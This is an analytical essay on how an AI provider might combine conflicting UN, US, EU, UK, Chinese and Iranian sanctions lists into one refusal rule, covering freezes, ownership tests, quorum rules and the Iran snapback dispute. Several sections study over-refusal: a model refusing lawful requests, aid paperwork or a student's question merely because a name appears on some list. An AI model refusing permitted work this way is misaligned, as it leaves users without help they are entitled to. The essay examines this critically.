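# Combining divergent sanctions lists into one AI model's refusal policy

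## What sanctions lists are and where an AI model meets them

A sanctions list is an official register of people, companies, organisations, ships and aircraft with which a government restricts dealings. The United Nations, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each keep one. The lists differ in content and size. The United Nations Security Council's consolidated list held 684 individuals and 193 entities in March 2025, while the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, counts over 5,700 parties under EU sanctions in *What types of sanctions are in place*.

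Most firms can manage the disagreement between lists because they trade in a few places and follow the lists in force there. An AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude, by contrast, answers people in many countries and refuses some of their requests. If the company behind the model (the provider) wants some of those refusals to follow sanctions, it needs a rule for when the lists disagree, such as when the US has listed a party and the EU has not. No AI developer appears to have published such a rule, so claims about what a model should do are mostly inferred from laws that legislators wrote with banks, traders and shipowners in mind.

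### What a designation does

A designation is the formal act by which a government or international body puts a named party on its list. A listed party is one that appears on at least one list. The main consequence of designation is an asset freeze, which American officials call blocking. *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026), a joint comparison by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) and its British counterpart, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), explains how a freeze works. From the moment of designation, people under the sanctioning state's jurisdiction may not deal in the listed party's property, and anyone holding some of it must freeze and report it. Besides bank balances, OFAC counts contracts, other intangible assets and even contingent future interests as property.

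A freeze alone would not stop people from giving the target new assets, so British and EU law also forbid making funds or "economic resources" available to it. The UK defines economic resources as assets of any kind, tangible or intangible, that are not funds but can be used to obtain funds, goods or services. Some bans on services follow from this rule, and others are stated expressly. The EU Sanctions Map, an official guide to EU measures, shows a ban on arms-related technical advice, training and assistance for listed members of the Taliban. The European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)* also refers to a June 2020 opinion on services and labour as economic resources. American law needs less interpretation here because it generally bars US persons from transactions with a fully blocked party.

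A finished tender document that a chatbot writes for a listed shipping line would plausibly count as an economic resource, because the line can use it to obtain money. A paragraph of general knowledge seems much less likely to count. Both are guesses about how a court would rule.

Many designations also carry a travel ban. According to the UK Government's notes on its designations data, *Russia sanctions* (2022), most individuals on its list face both an asset freeze and a travel ban, while some face only the freeze. Border authorities enforce travel bans, which require no action from a software company.

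Some listings are narrower still and prohibit only certain dealings, such as buying a party's publicly traded securities. OFAC keeps these on separate lists from its full freezes, which are on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). The UN also attaches specific measures to each name. Presence on a list is therefore a crude test, and a sensible refusal rule would count only listings that carry an asset freeze, which for the US means the SDN List.

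### Whom each list binds

The UN list binds states. Security Council committees draw it up from information that states submit, as the Council of Europe explains in *United Nations Sanctions*, and each member state must then implement it through national measures. A UN listing therefore applies to a private company through its own country's law.

The other three lists bind people and firms directly. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), American sanctions apply to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to anyone inside the United States, and to companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. Foreigners may not cause an American to break the rules, and under some programmes those who re-export certain American goods, technology or services must comply even if no American takes part. This last rule might matter to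 a European firm that resells access to an American model, though nobody drafted it for that case.

In the EU, the member states adopt sanctions unanimously in the Council of the European Union. The resulting law binds EU nationals anywhere, companies incorporated in a member state, and everyone on EU territory. According to the legal guide *Sanctions 2026*, from Chambers and Partners, it also binds any company for business it does even partly within the EU. The EU Sanctions Helpdesk tells small firms in *The EU sanctions primer for SMEs* that EU sanctions are not extraterritorial, which holds for a foreign company whose business is wholly outside the EU. UK sanctions similarly cover UK persons everywhere, everyone in the country, and foreigners whose activity has a British connection. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office maintains the UK Sanctions List, and the Office of Financial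 Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) enforces the financial sanctions.

An American provider that sells subscriptions in Munich and Leeds must follow the US list in everything it does, and very probably the EU and UK lists in the German and British parts of its business. These legal obligations apply whatever refusal rule the provider chooses for its model.

Being on a sanctions list is not quite the same as being off limits. Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state threatens against foreigners outside its jurisdiction who deal with its targets. The United States can, for instance, cut a foreign bank off from its accounts at American banks. OFAC reports that explicit use of secondary sanctions has become more common, and most of its programmes have always let it sanction foreigners for "material support" to a target. A Brazilian trader may therefore have good reason to avoid a party that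 no Brazilian law mentions. A general licence, by contrast, permits a class of dealings that sanctions would otherwise forbid. It is published, and anyone who meets its terms can rely on it without applying, so a Texan covered by one may lawfully pay a party on the SDN List.

### Companies that no list names

Freezing a tycoon's assets would achieve little if his holding company could keep trading, so each jurisdiction has an ownership rule that extends the restrictions to companies that a listed party owns or, in some versions, controls. *Why is ownership and control important?*, from the EU Sanctions Helpdesk, explains that most such companies do not appear on the EU list by name because shareholdings change and new companies are easy to create. For May 2022, the UK Government counted 106 entities listed in response to the invasion of Ukraine and estimated that the same sanctions covered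 more than 420 of their subsidiaries, or roughly four unnamed companies for each listed entity.

Small differences between the tests change which companies are covered. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule is based on ownership alone. A company counts as blocked if listed parties together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. The EU also adds stakes together and uses the same threshold, though until July 2024 it required more than 50 per cent. *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the change. The EU also has a separate test of control, which a listed party can meet by, for example, holding the power to appoint most of the board. The UK has a control test too, but its ownership threshold is more than 50 per cent of the shares or votes, and it generally does not add up the stakes of separate listed parties unless something like a joint arrangement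 links them.

Three invented companies show the effect:

| Who holds what | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed party owns exactly 50% | Covered | Presumed covered | Not covered by ownership alone |
| Two unconnected listed parties own 30% each | Covered | Presumed covered | Generally not covered |
| One listed party owns 40% and can appoint most of the board | Not covered | Presumed covered | Covered |

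The word "presumed" in the EU column matters because the presumption can be rebutted. In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a 50 per cent stake creates a presumption of control over an unlisted company and its funds, and that both the company and its listed shareholder must have the chance to rebut it (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24*, 2026). In May, the Court ruled that a freeze can reach assets in a trust even without a direct legal link to the listed person, according to Reuters' *EU can freeze Russian assets held by trusts, court rules* (2026).

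A later case partly clarified what counts as control. Lithuania had put an electricity importer, Inter Rao Lietuva, on a national list of companies controlled by EU-listed people, on the theory that President Putin controlled it through the Russian state's indirect holdings. *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (Global Sanctions, 2026) reports that member states may keep such lists, but that a "link" to a listed person is not enough to put a company on one, and that the autocratic character of the Russian state does not by itself prove control. France and Latvia publish similar lists, so "the EU list" is in practice one register with several national supplements.

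An AI model that only compares names will miss most of the companies in an example like the British one. If it instead tries to reason about control, it has to answer a question that the Court of Justice sent back to Lithuanian judges, who had the evidence.

### Accounts, transactions and questions

Sanctions can affect a model at three points. Suppose Viktor Karsholm, an invented shipowner, and his company, Karsholm Freight, are both on the SDN List.

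- In the account case, Karsholm himself signs up for a paid subscription.
- In the transaction case, a purchasing manager in Lyon asks the model to draft a contract with Karsholm Freight, or asks it, as an agent with access to her firm's bank account, to pay the company's invoice.
- In the information case, a student in Nairobi asks why the United States listed Karsholm Freight and how many ships it runs.

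Karsholm's subscription is a matter for the provider. If a list that binds the provider bars it from serving him, it must turn him away, even if he only wants help with a birthday poem. The company can check identity documents, payment details and location, and it can apply to OFAC for a specific licence if it thinks it has grounds. The model can do very little of this and usually does not know who is typing.

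Sanctions law places duties on people and companies, not on AI models, so a model refuses a request on sanctions grounds because its provider trained or instructed it to. The provider may be trying to meet its own legal duty, or it may want the model to avoid certain parties whether or not the law requires it. Providers have a financial motive to go beyond the law because OFAC and OFSI can both impose civil penalties on a firm that did not know it was dealing with a listed party. The US maximum under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation in January 2025.

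Paying the invoice is the task closest to what the law was written to cover, because money moves. Even there, "refuse" only roughly describes the legal duty. OFAC distinguishes between rejecting a forbidden transaction, which means not carrying it out, and blocking property in which a listed party has an interest. Blocked funds must go into a separate interest-bearing account in the United States and may not leave it without authorisation. If an AI agent working for an American importer receives $5,000 from Karsholm Freight and sends it back, meaning to refuse it, the importer has broken the freeze. Drafting the contract is less directly connected to the movement of money, and whether the provider "deals" with Karsholm Freight by doing so is open to argument.

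The student doesn't pay Karsholm or give him anything, and American law exempts some exchanges of information from sanctions. A model that reacted only to the name would still refuse her. It would also refuse the compliance officer who asks about Karsholm Freight because he wants to obey the sanctions.

A name alone is weak evidence of identity. The UN grades the aliases on its list by quality and warns that the low-quality ones are probably not enough on their own to identify anyone. If a bank mistakes someone for a listed person with the same name, OFAC advises them to show official identification, which a model rarely sees.

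### The rules as functions

The candidate rules are easiest to compare in notation. Let $n$ be the number of lists being combined, for example $n = 4$ for those of the UN, the US, the EU and the UK. For a party $p$, let $c(p)$ be the number of these lists that include it. A list can be read as including only the parties it names, or also those covered by an ownership rule. The wider reading can raise $c(p)$ but never lower it. Let $F(x)$ be the set of all parties on at least one list in force at place $x$, let $u$ be the user's location, and let $h$ be the provider's home state.

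- Any-list rule: refuse if $c(p) \geq 1$.
- Agreement rule: refuse if $c(p) = n$.
- Quorum rule: refuse if $c(p) \geq k$, for some fixed $k$ from 1 to $n$.
- User-jurisdiction rule: refuse if $p$ is in $F(u)$.
- Home-state rule: refuse if $p$ is in $F(h)$.

The any-list rule ($k = 1$) and the agreement rule ($k = n$) are the two extremes of the quorum rule, so the options can be described as four basic rules and one family that joins two of them. A user's location doesn't affect the answer under any quorum, but it does under the user-jurisdiction rule, so different users of the same model get different answers. Under the home-state rule, the same user gets different answers from different providers.

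If at least one list is in force at a place, and every such list is among the $n$ chosen, the rule based on that place refuses every party that the agreement rule refuses and no party that the any-list rule allows. This is because a party on all $n$ lists is on the local ones, and a party on a local list is on at least one of the $n$. The result can fail if a local list is not among the $n$. For example, Japan has its own sanctions list, so for a user in Tokyo the user-jurisdiction rule might refuse a party that the any-list rule, applied to the four lists above, would allow.

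Suppose Karsholm Freight is on the US list but not on the UN, EU or UK lists, so $c(p) = 1$. Two users, one in Houston and one in Lyon, ask the model to draft the same contract with the company.

| Rule | User in Houston | User in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Any-list | Refuse | Refuse |
| Agreement | Draft it | Draft it |
| Quorum, $k = 2$ | Draft it | Draft it |
| User-jurisdiction | Refuse | Draft it |
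| Home-state, American provider | Refuse | Refuse |
| Home-state, French provider | Draft it | Draft it |

For an American provider, the any-list and home-state rules give the same result here, but they would differ for a company listed only by the EU. The quorum result would change with one more designation. If the UK also listed Karsholm Freight, the model would refuse both users under that rule.

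The table shows what each rule prescribes, which can differ from what the law requires. A French provider using the home-state rule would help the Houston user make a deal that US law forbids her to make. The Lyon user gets her contract under the user-jurisdiction rule but may then be exposed to US secondary sanctions. None of the formulas covers general licences, so every rule that refuses Karsholm Freight would still refuse a deal that OFAC had expressly permitted, unless the provider added an exception.

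### Too many refusals, or too few

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have served, and under-refusal means serving a request that it should have refused. Counting either one requires a standard for which requests the model should serve.

There are three natural standards for judging a refusal: whether serving the request is lawful for the provider, whether it is lawful for the user where the user is, and whether the listed party deserves to go without the service. Suppose an American provider's model receives 100 requests to pay Karsholm Freight through the provider's own payment tool, 40 from users in the United States and 60 from users in France. No licence or exemption applies, and the model refuses them all. It has made no mistakes by the first standard, because an American company may not handle any of these payments, but it has over-refused 60 times by the second,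 once for each request from France. If it had made all 100 payments instead, it would have under-refused 100 times by the first standard and 40 times by the second.

It is harder to say whether a company deserves to be refused. OFAC explains that some designations are based on conduct and others on status, such as a role in a government or a close family tie to a blocked person. If the United States listed Karsholm Freight for carrying weapons, and it did carry them, then all 100 refusals were right and the European list is missing a company that belongs on it. But if the company is listed only because Viktor Karsholm married a minister's daughter, many people would say all 100 refusals were wrong, including the 40 that American law required of both the provider and the user.

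The legal standards can at least be checked in principle, but they can also conflict. A provider that operates in several countries may be required to refuse a request under one country's sanctions and forbidden to refuse it under another's blocking law, which bars firms from complying with specified foreign sanctions.

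## Refusing anyone who is on any major list

Under the any-list rule, the strictest government decides for every user, because a single listing is enough to make the model refuse.

### Why a provider might want it

The main practical advantage of the any-list rule is that the provider doesn't need to know where the user is. An IP address can give the wrong country if the user is on a virtual private network. Even the correct country can mislead, since a buyer in Lyon may work for a firm in Houston. The model checks each name against one merged list and gives every user the same answer, so nobody can get a different one by changing a country setting.

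The rule also produces the fewest under-refusals, whichever standard is used to judge them. As long as the merged list includes the local ones, all the other rules would also allow any request that the any-list rule allows.

Users may sometimes be glad of a refusal that their own law doesn't require. In November 2026, the United States expanded its sanctions on foreign businesses linked to Cuba and sanctioned two Chinese firms, according to Business Standard's *Beijing opposes US sanctions on two Chinese firms, vows to hit back* (2026). A trader in Lagos who signs a contract with a party on the SDN List may also risk being sanctioned, and a refusal would steer her away from that. But this protection is limited, because in the Cuban case the risk comes from business links with Cuba, and a Cuban customer may not be on any list. A warning might serve her as well as a refusal, since she could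 then decide whether the deal was worth the risk.

### Companies that screen against several lists

The closest precedent for refusing anyone on any major list is in banking. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 large banks including HSBC and JP Morgan Chase, published its *Sanctions Screening Guidance* in January 2019 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2019). The guidance describes a global bank that prohibits any dealing with a party sanctioned by the US, the UN, the EU, the bank's home country or any number of its core markets. It doesn't recommend this rule to every bank, and a small bank that operates in one country may decide to follow only that country's law.

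Under the guidance, banks should also decide which lists to apply everywhere and which to apply only locally. An AI provider could do the same by applying the US, EU and UN lists to all users and adding, say, the Canadian list for users in Canada. It would then need to know where some of its users are, which would make the rule less simple.

When a bank customer's name matches one on a sanctions list, the Wolfsberg Group treats the alert as only a first step. A trained reviewer then compares details such as date and place of birth to see whether the customer is the listed person, and the bank can record false matches so that the same customer doesn't trigger another alert. A model that refuses as soon as it recognises a name skips this review. The banks' example therefore supports checking names against many lists, but it gives much less support to refusing because of a name alone.

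There is little evidence from AI companies. Speak AI, which sells transcription and language-analysis software, has a policy of screening customers, partners and vendors against "applicable sanctions lists", such as the American, EU, UN, British and Canadian lists. It restricts or denies service to sanctioned parties. The policy covers accounts and payments but doesn't address which user requests the software should refuse. "Applicable" could also mean either all five lists or only those that legally bind the company.

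A provider could buy most of what it needs to apply this rule. Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions* describes a Latvian service that covers EU, UN, US, British, Latvian and Canadian data. OpenSanctions' *Consolidated Sanctions* goes further and combines all the designated parties from the sanctions lists OpenSanctions collects.

### A veto for every listing government

The main objection is that the rule lets each listing government switch off part of the service for the whole world. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations. Suppose that the measures include an asset freeze and that none of the five was on a list before. Under the any-list rule, the effects would run as follows:

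1. On 18 October, $c(p) = 0$ for each entity, and the model helps a buyer in Jakarta draft a contract with one of them.
2. On 19 October, the American decision raises $c(p)$ to 1, and the model refuses the buyer in Jakarta along with everyone else.
3. The EU and the UK look at the evidence and decide against listing the entities. Their decisions change nothing, because $c(p)$ is still 1.
4. The refusals end only when Washington removes the entities from its list.

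If any one government lists a party, the model refuses that party worldwide until every government that has listed it delists it. Adding another list can only increase the number of refusals.

This example is a little unfair for an American provider, since US law binds it anyway. The any-list rule changes what such a company does when, for instance, only Britain has listed a party and the user is in Jakarta. Neither American nor Indonesian law requires a refusal in that case, but the user loses the service because of the British listing.

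American courts require only a "reasonable basis" for an OFAC listing, a lower standard than in an ordinary civil case, as Morrison Foerster's *Checking OFAC Lists Is Not Processing of Criminal Data* explains. That standard may suit a freeze that a government wants to impose before the money is moved. It is a weaker reason to refuse service in countries whose own governments have looked at the same party and not sanctioned it. Mistakes also take time to correct. When someone petitions to leave the list, OFAC aims to send its first questionnaire within 90 days, and a person on several lists must repeat the process with each government.

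Defenders of the rule can reply that governments already have this kind of power over global banks, and that losing a chatbot's help with a contract is much less serious than losing a bank account. That seems right as long as the buyer can turn to a different model, but it would be less convincing if all the leading providers merged the same lists.

### Which lists count as major

The four lists used so far are all Western or international. China, Iran and Russia also list people and organisations, many of them Western, and a provider that leaves out their lists has to explain why.

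On 26 December 2025, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Decision on Taking Countermeasures Against U.S. Military-Related Companies and Senior Executives* (2025) froze the Chinese assets of 20 American companies and ten executives after a US arms sale to Taiwan. It also prohibited everyone in China from "transaction, cooperation and other activities" with them. The targets include Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation, Boeing's operations in St. Louis and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. If this counted as a major list, a model would have to refuse to help a machine shop in Ohio bid for a Northrop Grumman subcontract.

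On 21 February 2026, Iran's foreign ministry declared the navies and air forces of all EU member states terrorist organisations, two days after the EU had done the same to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Kurdistan24's *Iran Declares EU Naval and Air Forces ‘Terrorist’* (2026). On 1 November the ministry added the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force and MI6, according to Xinhua's *Iran designates Britain's navy, air force, MI6 as "terrorist, hostile" entities* (2026). A model that applied both lists would refuse to deal with the Revolutionary Guard and with every navy in the EU.

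Few providers outside those countries would want such results, but it is surprisingly hard to find a neutral-sounding test that excludes these lists but includes the Western ones.

Counting only asset freezes, as the previous section suggested, excludes some of these measures. One is Russia's entry ban on European officials, which it widened in April 2026. A model could not have applied that ban in any case, because the foreign ministry gave neither names nor numbers (The Moscow Times, 2026). Also excluded are China's June 2026 measures, which put ten American firms under export controls and barred government purchases of products from 46 entities, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). The export controls do apply outside China, since people in third countries may not pass dual-use goods from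 China to the ten firms (Fortune, 2026). But the December 2025 decision still counts, because it is a full freeze with a ban on dealings, much like an SDN listing.

Economic weight doesn't help either, because China's list would qualify before the UK's. Practical effect looks more promising, but it doesn't clearly separate the two lists. Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) calls the December listings "largely symbolic", presumably because American arms makers have few assets in China to freeze. A British freeze on a militia commander with no British assets is symbolic in the same way, yet the UK list would still count as major.

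A provider might decide which lists are "major" by the quality of their data. In the forum thread *Improving data on China's sanctions*, a member of the OpenSanctions team says that China publishes no structured data on its targets, so the team doesn't update its Chinese dataset automatically. For Iran, OpenSanctions schedules a daily collection from the foreign ministry's website. The provider might therefore count Iran and leave out China, which would be an odd meaning of "major".

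Another idea is to exclude retaliatory sanctions. OpenSanctions tags the Chinese data as counter-sanctions, and Iran expressly invoked reciprocity against the EU. But the December decision was a response to an arms sale, even though its legal basis is a law on countering foreign sanctions. China also has lists that aren't responses to anyone's sanctions, such as the programme against "Diehard 'Taiwan Independence' Separatists" catalogued in OpenSanctions' *Chinese Counter-Measures List*.

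The most defensible test is probably whether a list legally binds the provider somewhere it does business, which is close to the Wolfsberg Group's idea of core markets. Under this test, an American company that sells nothing in China could leave out the Chinese list without judging China's motives. It might also have a legal reason to do so. Casares-Lauritsen points out in *Where Counter-Sanctions Liability Actually Lives* that US antiboycott rules have penalised Americans for complying with foreign boycotts since 1977. Those rules could conceivably apply to a provider that enforced a foreign government's list against American firms.

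This test gives different results for different providers. A Chinese company that followed it would refuse Northrop Grumman, an American one would refuse the Revolutionary Guard, and each could say that it applied every major list. The choice has political effects even if it is made for commercial reasons.

A developer who buys a ready-made list still has to choose which sources to use. The consolidated OpenSanctions collection contains both the Chinese and the Iranian data. Socure's *Watchlist Sanctions List Sources*, the catalogue of a commercial screening service, includes the extremism and terrorism list of Russia's financial monitoring agency alongside lists from Norway, Qatar and the Philippines. An engineer who switched on every available source would make the model enforce Russian and Iranian policy.

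### Refusing more than the law requires

The any-list rule makes a model refuse some requests that no applicable law forbids. Banks have done the same for years. Alena Douhan, the UN special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, calls this overcompliance, which she defines as "self-imposed restraints beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions". Her examples include banks that turn people away because they were born in a sanctioned country, and companies that refuse transactions the authorities have expressly allowed.

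Aid and medicine suffer in particular. *Secondary sanctions, overcompliance and human rights* (Douhan, 2023) cites cases involving life-saving drugs, medical equipment, money for operations, and relief after natural disasters in Syria and Türkiye. A shipment may need a manufacturer, a bank, an insurer and a carrier, and a refusal by any one of them can stop it. If an aid group used a model to draft its contracts and customs forms, a refusal by the model could also hold up the work.

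These cases don't show how common such refusals are. Several of the governments that sent Douhan evidence, including those of Iran, Russia and Syria, were under sanctions and had an interest in her findings. Some of the sanctioning states and companies she wrote to declined to engage with her.

The usual explanation is that firms can face large penalties for serving a sanctioned party but lose little by refusing a legitimate one. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay about $9 billion in 2014 for violating US sanctions. OFAC's settlements totaled $42.7 million in 2022 and more than $556 million in the first half of 2023. Macfarlanes' *United Nations tells global banks* quotes an earlier guidance note in which Douhan herself says that banks over-comply to reduce the risks of "inadvertent violations".

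A small calculation shows how strong the incentive to refuse can be. Let $v$ be what a provider earns from serving a customer, $L$ the penalty if the customer turns out to be off limits, and $q$ the probability of that. Serving the customer is profitable on average only if $(1-q)v > qL$, or $q < v/(v+L)$. If a subscription earns 20 dollars and the penalty is the US maximum of 377,700 dollars, the provider loses money on average by serving anyone with more than about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being off limits. Actual penalties are often far below the maximum. The cryptocurrency exchange Bittrex settled 116,421 apparent violations for 24.3 million dollars, or about 209 dollars each, and a penalty of that size raises the threshold to roughly 1 in 11. Neither threshold accounts for what a wrongly refused customer loses, because the provider doesn't bear that loss.

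This explains why a provider would refuse doubtful customers. It is a weaker defence of the any-list rule, which also requires refusal when the deal is clearly lawful for everyone involved. In those cases, the only remaining reason to refuse is the threat of secondary sanctions or a wish to keep things simple.

Refusing a customer can now also lead to legal liability. In a case that the Shanghai Maritime Court published in June 2026, a Singapore carrier had returned cargo after learning that it was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua. The shipper was an unlisted Hong Kong affiliate of a Chinese manufacturer under US export restrictions. The court held that compliance with a foreign measure was no defence and ordered the carrier to pay about 4.99 million yuan plus interest. Casares-Lauritsen reads the reported record as showing that the carrier's internal compliance programme required the return,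 but that no US prohibition binding on the carrier did. The ruling is a first-instance decision that also rests on a second, independent ground, but China's highest court has published it as a model for other courts. A provider with assets in China that refused a Chinese customer under an any-list policy would have a similar problem, since it could not point to a law that required the refusal.

Legal 500's *Update On Counter Sanctions And Their Impact On Multinationals* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China also sanctioned several American businesses, including due diligence and certification firms, for supporting foreign measures. Companies that help others comply with such measures can therefore end up on a list themselves.

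### Foreign lists and European data protection law

Some EU companies also fear that checking people against the American list falls under the rules on data about "criminal convictions and offences", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves to the member states. EU companies must screen against EU and national lists anyway, so a European provider would face this problem only if it added foreign lists.

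Morrison Foerster, a law firm, argues that the fear is mistaken. People get onto the OFAC list without a conviction and usually without a criminal charge. Listing is meant to prevent harm, and the owner of frozen property keeps title to it, whereas a criminal seizure transfers title to the state. The firm concedes that some conduct, such as support for terrorism, can lead to both a listing and a prosecution. This weakens its argument, because an accusation of financing terrorists looks a lot like data about an offence, whatever procedure produced it. No data protection authority appears to have ruled on the question.

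Even if the law firm is right, a model that checked every name its users typed would process data about many more people than a bank does. A bank screens its customers and the other parties to their payments, but the model would also screen people such as users' neighbours, former spouses and favourite writers. A European regulator might well ask why the provider needed to do this.

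## Refusing only where the lists agree

Under the agreement rule, a model refuses only parties that are on every chosen list. The American sanctions of October 2026 on five Chinese entities would not have changed its refusals on their own. The model would have kept helping the buyer in Jakarta until all the other governments had listed the same entities, and its refusals would stop if one of those governments later removed them from its list.

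A provider can rely on the UN list alone, because states have to agree before a name goes on it. It can also compare several national lists and refuse only when a name appears on all of them or on a minimum number of them.

### The case for waiting for agreement

A government may list a person or organization to protect a domestic industry or to punish a rival. Some governments have listed journalists, activist networks and opposition parties as terrorists or extremists, according to *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*, from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Technology companies use GIFCT to share information about terrorist content.

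Rival governments have little reason to support each other's trade policies. If the United States and China both freeze the same man's assets, neither country's trade policy is a likely explanation, and it becomes more plausible that he did something both governments object to. Their agreement is better evidence about him than either listing alone.

The argument is weaker when the lists that agree come from allies. A listing shared by the US, the EU and the UK probably doesn't serve only one country's interest, but it may still serve a Western one. Of the four lists used so far, only the UN's requires the consent of governments that regularly oppose each other.

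The rule also limits any one government's power over a service used worldwide, because a hasty listing in London or a vindictive one in Washington cannot cut a party off by itself. The rule produces the fewest over-refusals, as long as the chosen lists include those in force where the user and the provider are.

### Who can force a refusal and who can block one

A new UN sanctions programme needs a Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto. A committee of all 15 Council members then manages the names by consensus. Even a temporary member can therefore keep a name off the list, and no single government can normally force the model to refuse.

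With national lists, a government can block a refusal by not listing the party. If the provider requires agreement among the US, the EU and the UK, any of 29 governments can do this, because an EU listing needs the consent of all 27 member states.

Refusing only the parties that every list names is worthwhile only if the provider leaves the UN list out of the comparison. Including it would limit refusals to UN-listed parties, which is close to using the UN list alone. Adding China's list to the American, European and British ones would probably leave almost nobody to refuse, because China's freezes fall largely on American arms makers, which the United States is unlikely to list.

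Under a quorum of $k$, any $k$ of the $n$ listing authorities can together force a refusal, and any $n-k+1$ can block one by declining to list. The table treats the EU as one authority.

| Rule | Needed to force a refusal | Needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| All of three lists | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three lists | 2 | 2 |
| Two of five lists | 2 | 4 |
| Three of five lists | 3 | 3 |

A single government's listing can still decide whether the model refuses, but only if enough other governments have already listed the same company. If the quorum is two of three and the United States has already listed Karsholm Freight, a British listing would cut off the company's customers in Jakarta.

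The choice of lists matters as much as the choice of $k$. Two of three is a fairly demanding test when the three are the US, the EU and the UK. If the provider adds Canada and Australia and keeps $k$ at two, any two of five friendly governments can force a refusal. The provider could instead require at least one listing from each of two rival blocs, but that would again leave the list almost empty.

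A proposal close to a quorum already exists for terrorist groups. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2019), GIFCT's academic research arm, recommended that companies, governments and academics build a shared database of possible terrorist entities, from which users could produce different lists by choosing different inclusion criteria. An AI provider could similarly record how many governments have listed each party and let a business customer choose a stricter $k$ than the default. GNET also advised companies to use even democratic governments' lists with caution, since each list is more likely to include some terrorist groups than others.

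### What the veto keeps off the UN list

The UN runs 15 sanctions programmes, according to *The Coordination Gap*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They deal mostly with shared concerns such as terrorism, and with particular countries only where none of the Security Council's five permanent members objects.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest omission from the UN list, since Russia can veto any resolution to punish it. CSIS also points to Iran's oil sales to China, where Russia and China could each block UN action. In both cases the United States and its allies have used their own lists instead. A model that followed only the UN list would have no sanctions-based reason to refuse to help with a contract with a Russian arms factory that the US, the EU and the UK had all listed over the war. Under a rule based on those three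 lists, the model would refuse.

A permanent member can also weaken an existing sanctions programme. In March 2024, a Russian veto ended the work of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea (Gulf News, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). Sanctioned people and organisations can stay on a list after the Council has lost its main source of evidence about who is helping them.

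### The dispute over Iran

Until September 2025, a provider could treat the UN list as accepted by everyone, whatever they thought of its coverage. Since then, Security Council members have disagreed about whether 121 of its entries have any legal force.

The Council set up a committee to oversee sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme under resolution 1737 in 2006. It suspended the sanctions under the nuclear deal of 2015, which it endorsed in resolution 2231. The deal contained a "snapback" procedure for restoring them, which the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes:

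1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member normally uses its veto to stop sanctions, but under this procedure it could use it to stop sanctions relief from continuing. France could in principle have sent the notification and then vetoed the resolution that would have kept the relief in place. One government could thus have forced the return of a whole UN list, and the agreement rule is supposed to deny any single government that power.

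France, Germany and the UK sent the notification together on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran Watch (2025), a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, counted 43 individuals and 78 entities on the restored list. If these 121 names were added to the 877 on the UN list in March 2025, they would make up about an eighth of the total.

Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) sets out the two legal positions. Russia and China say that the three European states had no standing to start the procedure and didn't follow it properly. On this view, the sanctions were never restored and all of them ended for good on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. The Europeans and most other Council members say that the notification was valid, so only the paragraphs that had suspended the sanctions have lapsed.

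Both sides' conclusions about October therefore depend on whether the August notification was valid. Russia's main argument is that states which broke the deal can't invoke its penalty clause. Its envoy told the Council in March 2026 that the United States had left the deal in 2018 and that the Europeans had lost their rights through "chronic violations". France's envoy replied that his country had never violated its obligations. The United States did leave, but it didn't send the notification, so Russia's argument holds only if the Europeans also broke the deal.

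The dispute has continued through 2026. On 12 March, Russia and China voted against discussing Iran under the old agenda item and lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In April the two governments apparently opposed an American request to update entries on the Iran list. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August the dispute had kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for any of its committees, the longest such delay in its history.

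On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel on Iran. The United States now plans a monitoring panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that on 27 October the Council again voted 11 to 2, with the same two abstentions, to adopt its agenda. In a letter of 2 December, Iran repeated that resolution 2231 and everything under it had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

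A provider that uses the UN list can't avoid this argument. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said in October that the UN's sanctions website shows the Iran measures as active, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. A model that takes its names from the UN will therefore follow the Western position and refuse the 121 parties. If the provider removes them because Russia and China object, it adopts their position and lets any permanent member shorten the list by disputing it afterwards.

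The choice makes little practical difference to a provider in London or Paris, because the UK and the EU have put the restored sanctions into their own law. It would matter more to a Chinese provider that had adopted the UN list because its own government had a veto over it.

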